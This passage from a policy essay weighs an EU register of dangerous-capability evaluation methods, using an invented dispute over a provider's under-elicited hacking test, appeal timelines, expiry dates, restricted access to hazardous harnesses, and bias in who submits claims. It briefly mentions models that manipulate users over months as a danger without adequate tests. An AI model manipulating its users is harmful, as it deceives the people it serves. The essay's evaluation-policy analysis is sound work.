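The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 54%, so the result doesn't prove that the model is above the 40% threshold. But the provider can no longer rely on its own test to show that the model is below it. The team's use of the public model doesn't help the provider either, because any refusals would have lowered the score.

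The provider's original result must meet the same standard. If the provider kept good logs, others can reproduce the 22%, and it remains an accurate measurement of a weak set-up. In that case, the Office would have no reason to accuse the provider of dishonesty.

#### The decision and an appeal

The Office could plausibly settle the technical question in about 20 weeks.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
| --- | --- |
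| 12 April | The team submits its claim and logs |
| 26 April | The Office finds the claim serious, marks the provider's method as contested and requests its records |
| 17 May | The provider replies |
| Mid-June | The safety institute finishes its rerun |
| Early July | A rapporteur and two contributors from the Scientific Panel write an opinion |
| End of July | The provider and the team comment on the opinion |
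| 30 August | The Office publishes its decision and updates the register |

These dates assume that everyone has time for the case and that the institute can get fresh tasks. Even on this schedule, a provider that releases a model every two months would have released two more by the end of August. Marking the method as contested after two weeks would warn other providers not to rely on it in the meantime.

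On this evidence, the Office should accept both of the team's claims. The provider's test fell short in February because it left out cheap and well-known tools. The new planning software becomes part of the state of the art on 30 August, or on a later date if the Office sets one to give providers time to adopt it.

If the provider's threshold had been 50%, its test would still have been inadequate, but its conclusion would have been easier to defend, since the model reached only 47% with the tools available in February. The Office should assess whether the test was adequate separately from whether the decision was correct, because a bad test can lead to a correct decision and even a good test can miss a danger that a later method reveals.

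A fine would require separate proceedings. Suppose the Commission sent its preliminary findings in October 2027 and issued a decision in March 2028. The provider would then have two months and ten days to challenge the decision in the EU courts, and a judgment might follow in 2030 or 2031.

A provider that objected only to the register entry would find it harder to sue. In 2021, the Court of Justice held in *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19) that guidelines from the European Banking Authority weren't open to an action for annulment because they had no binding legal effects. A signatory could argue that the Office's guidance is different, since the Code requires signatories to interpret their commitments in line with it. But the provider might have to wait for a decision addressed to it before a court would review the method.

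The university team would probably have no standing to sue. An internal review would help both sides. Either could ask for one within 30 days, and panel members who hadn't worked on the original opinion would have six weeks to answer. They would need to consider only whether the Office had ignored evidence or reasoned badly.

### Would a register freeze practice?

Critics of a register can find some good evidence in the Seville process. The European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions' *BAT reference documents* still lists a document on industrial cooling from December 2001 and several on chemicals from 2006 and 2007. The Commission aims to update each document within eight years. An evaluation method would go out of date much sooner, and a provider could cite the register entry as proof that it had done enough.

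One remedy is to give every entry an expiry date, for example six months after publication, to match the cycle on which providers normally update their reports. An entry would lapse unless someone showed that its method still worked. If the Office neglected old entries, it would then inconvenience the companies that relied on them, whereas in Seville an old document stays in force. The Office would also need to state that an entry gives no presumption of conformity, because the Code's standard is *at least* the state of the art.

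The register could also list methods that no longer qualify. The European Environmental Bureau wants the Seville documents to do more of this, and cites as a precedent the 2013 conclusions for chlorine plants, which ruled out the old mercury-cell process. A register for AI might rule out any hacking test that discards a model's reasoning when customers can keep it. An entry like that would stay correct for longer than a list of the best harnesses, and it would have revealed the invented provider's mistake before release.

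interface, a European think tank, describes the Code as an attempt to avoid both rules so specific that they quickly become obsolete and rules so vague that companies don't know what to do. A register with short-lived entries is a reasonable way to do the same for evaluation methods. Without expiry dates, it would probably do more harm than good.

### Methods too dangerous to publish

A set-up that brings out a model's hacking ability in tests is also useful for real attacks. If the Office published the code for the planning software in the invented dispute, attackers could use it to make the same model more effective at hacking.

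The memo proposes restricting access to sensitive details. The public entry might require testers to equip a model with software for planning long attacks, while only approved providers and evaluators could see the code. An independent institute could confirm that the restricted material matches the public description, much as STREAM allows for hazardous details in company reports.

Restricted entries create a fairness problem, because a company can't adopt a method it isn't allowed to see. The Office would need to record when each provider got access and treat that date as the day the method became available to it. New and small providers would need access on the same terms as large ones, or the register could give established companies an advantage.

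Secrecy would also mean fewer people could find mistakes in a method, though this would do less harm than giving attackers better tools. For most evaluations, the Office could publish nearly everything. Settings for memory, computing time and the number of attempts are seldom dangerous to reveal, and they caused most of the disagreement over ARC-AGI-3.

### Who would submit the most claims?

Under the memo's procedure, anyone can submit a method, but providers can do so more often than others. They have the most staff, the best access and the strongest interest in the outcome, so they could send the Office a steady supply of evidence supporting tests that they already run and find convenient.

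The Seville process has a similar weakness. Its rules allow European industry associations to coordinate the nomination of industry experts. The European Environmental Bureau complains that these associations, which represent a wide range of companies, sideline those with the most advanced techniques. Companies with the best filters may therefore have less influence than the many that would have to buy them.

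Evaluators, like providers, can have something to gain. One that sells virology tests would benefit if the register named its test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate models, and one declares an equity interest in Irregular. Declaring such interests is good practice, and the register should require it of everyone who submits a claim.

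Defenders of the memo can reply that the Office would judge evidence rather than count submissions, so a hundred weak claims from a large company shouldn't outweigh one good experiment by a university team. Verifiability helps because an independent rerun gives the same result whoever requests it. Seville's split views would also help, because readers could see which organisations opposed a decision and why.

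This reply works only for claims that reach the Office. Companies, government institutes and well-funded evaluators work on hacking tests, but far fewer people have the money or the access to study whether a model manipulates its users over several months. The register could end up thorough on hacking and almost empty on manipulation, even if the Office judged every submission fairly.

Paskov and colleagues suggest rewards for people who find risks, and open competitions to find new evaluation methods. The Office could use both to draw work towards neglected dangers, and could pay for reruns when a small team challenges a large provider. It could also publish the gaps in existing methods. If an entry stated that nobody has an adequate test for long-term manipulation, researchers would know where to work, and providers would know to leave a wider safety margin until somebody finds one.
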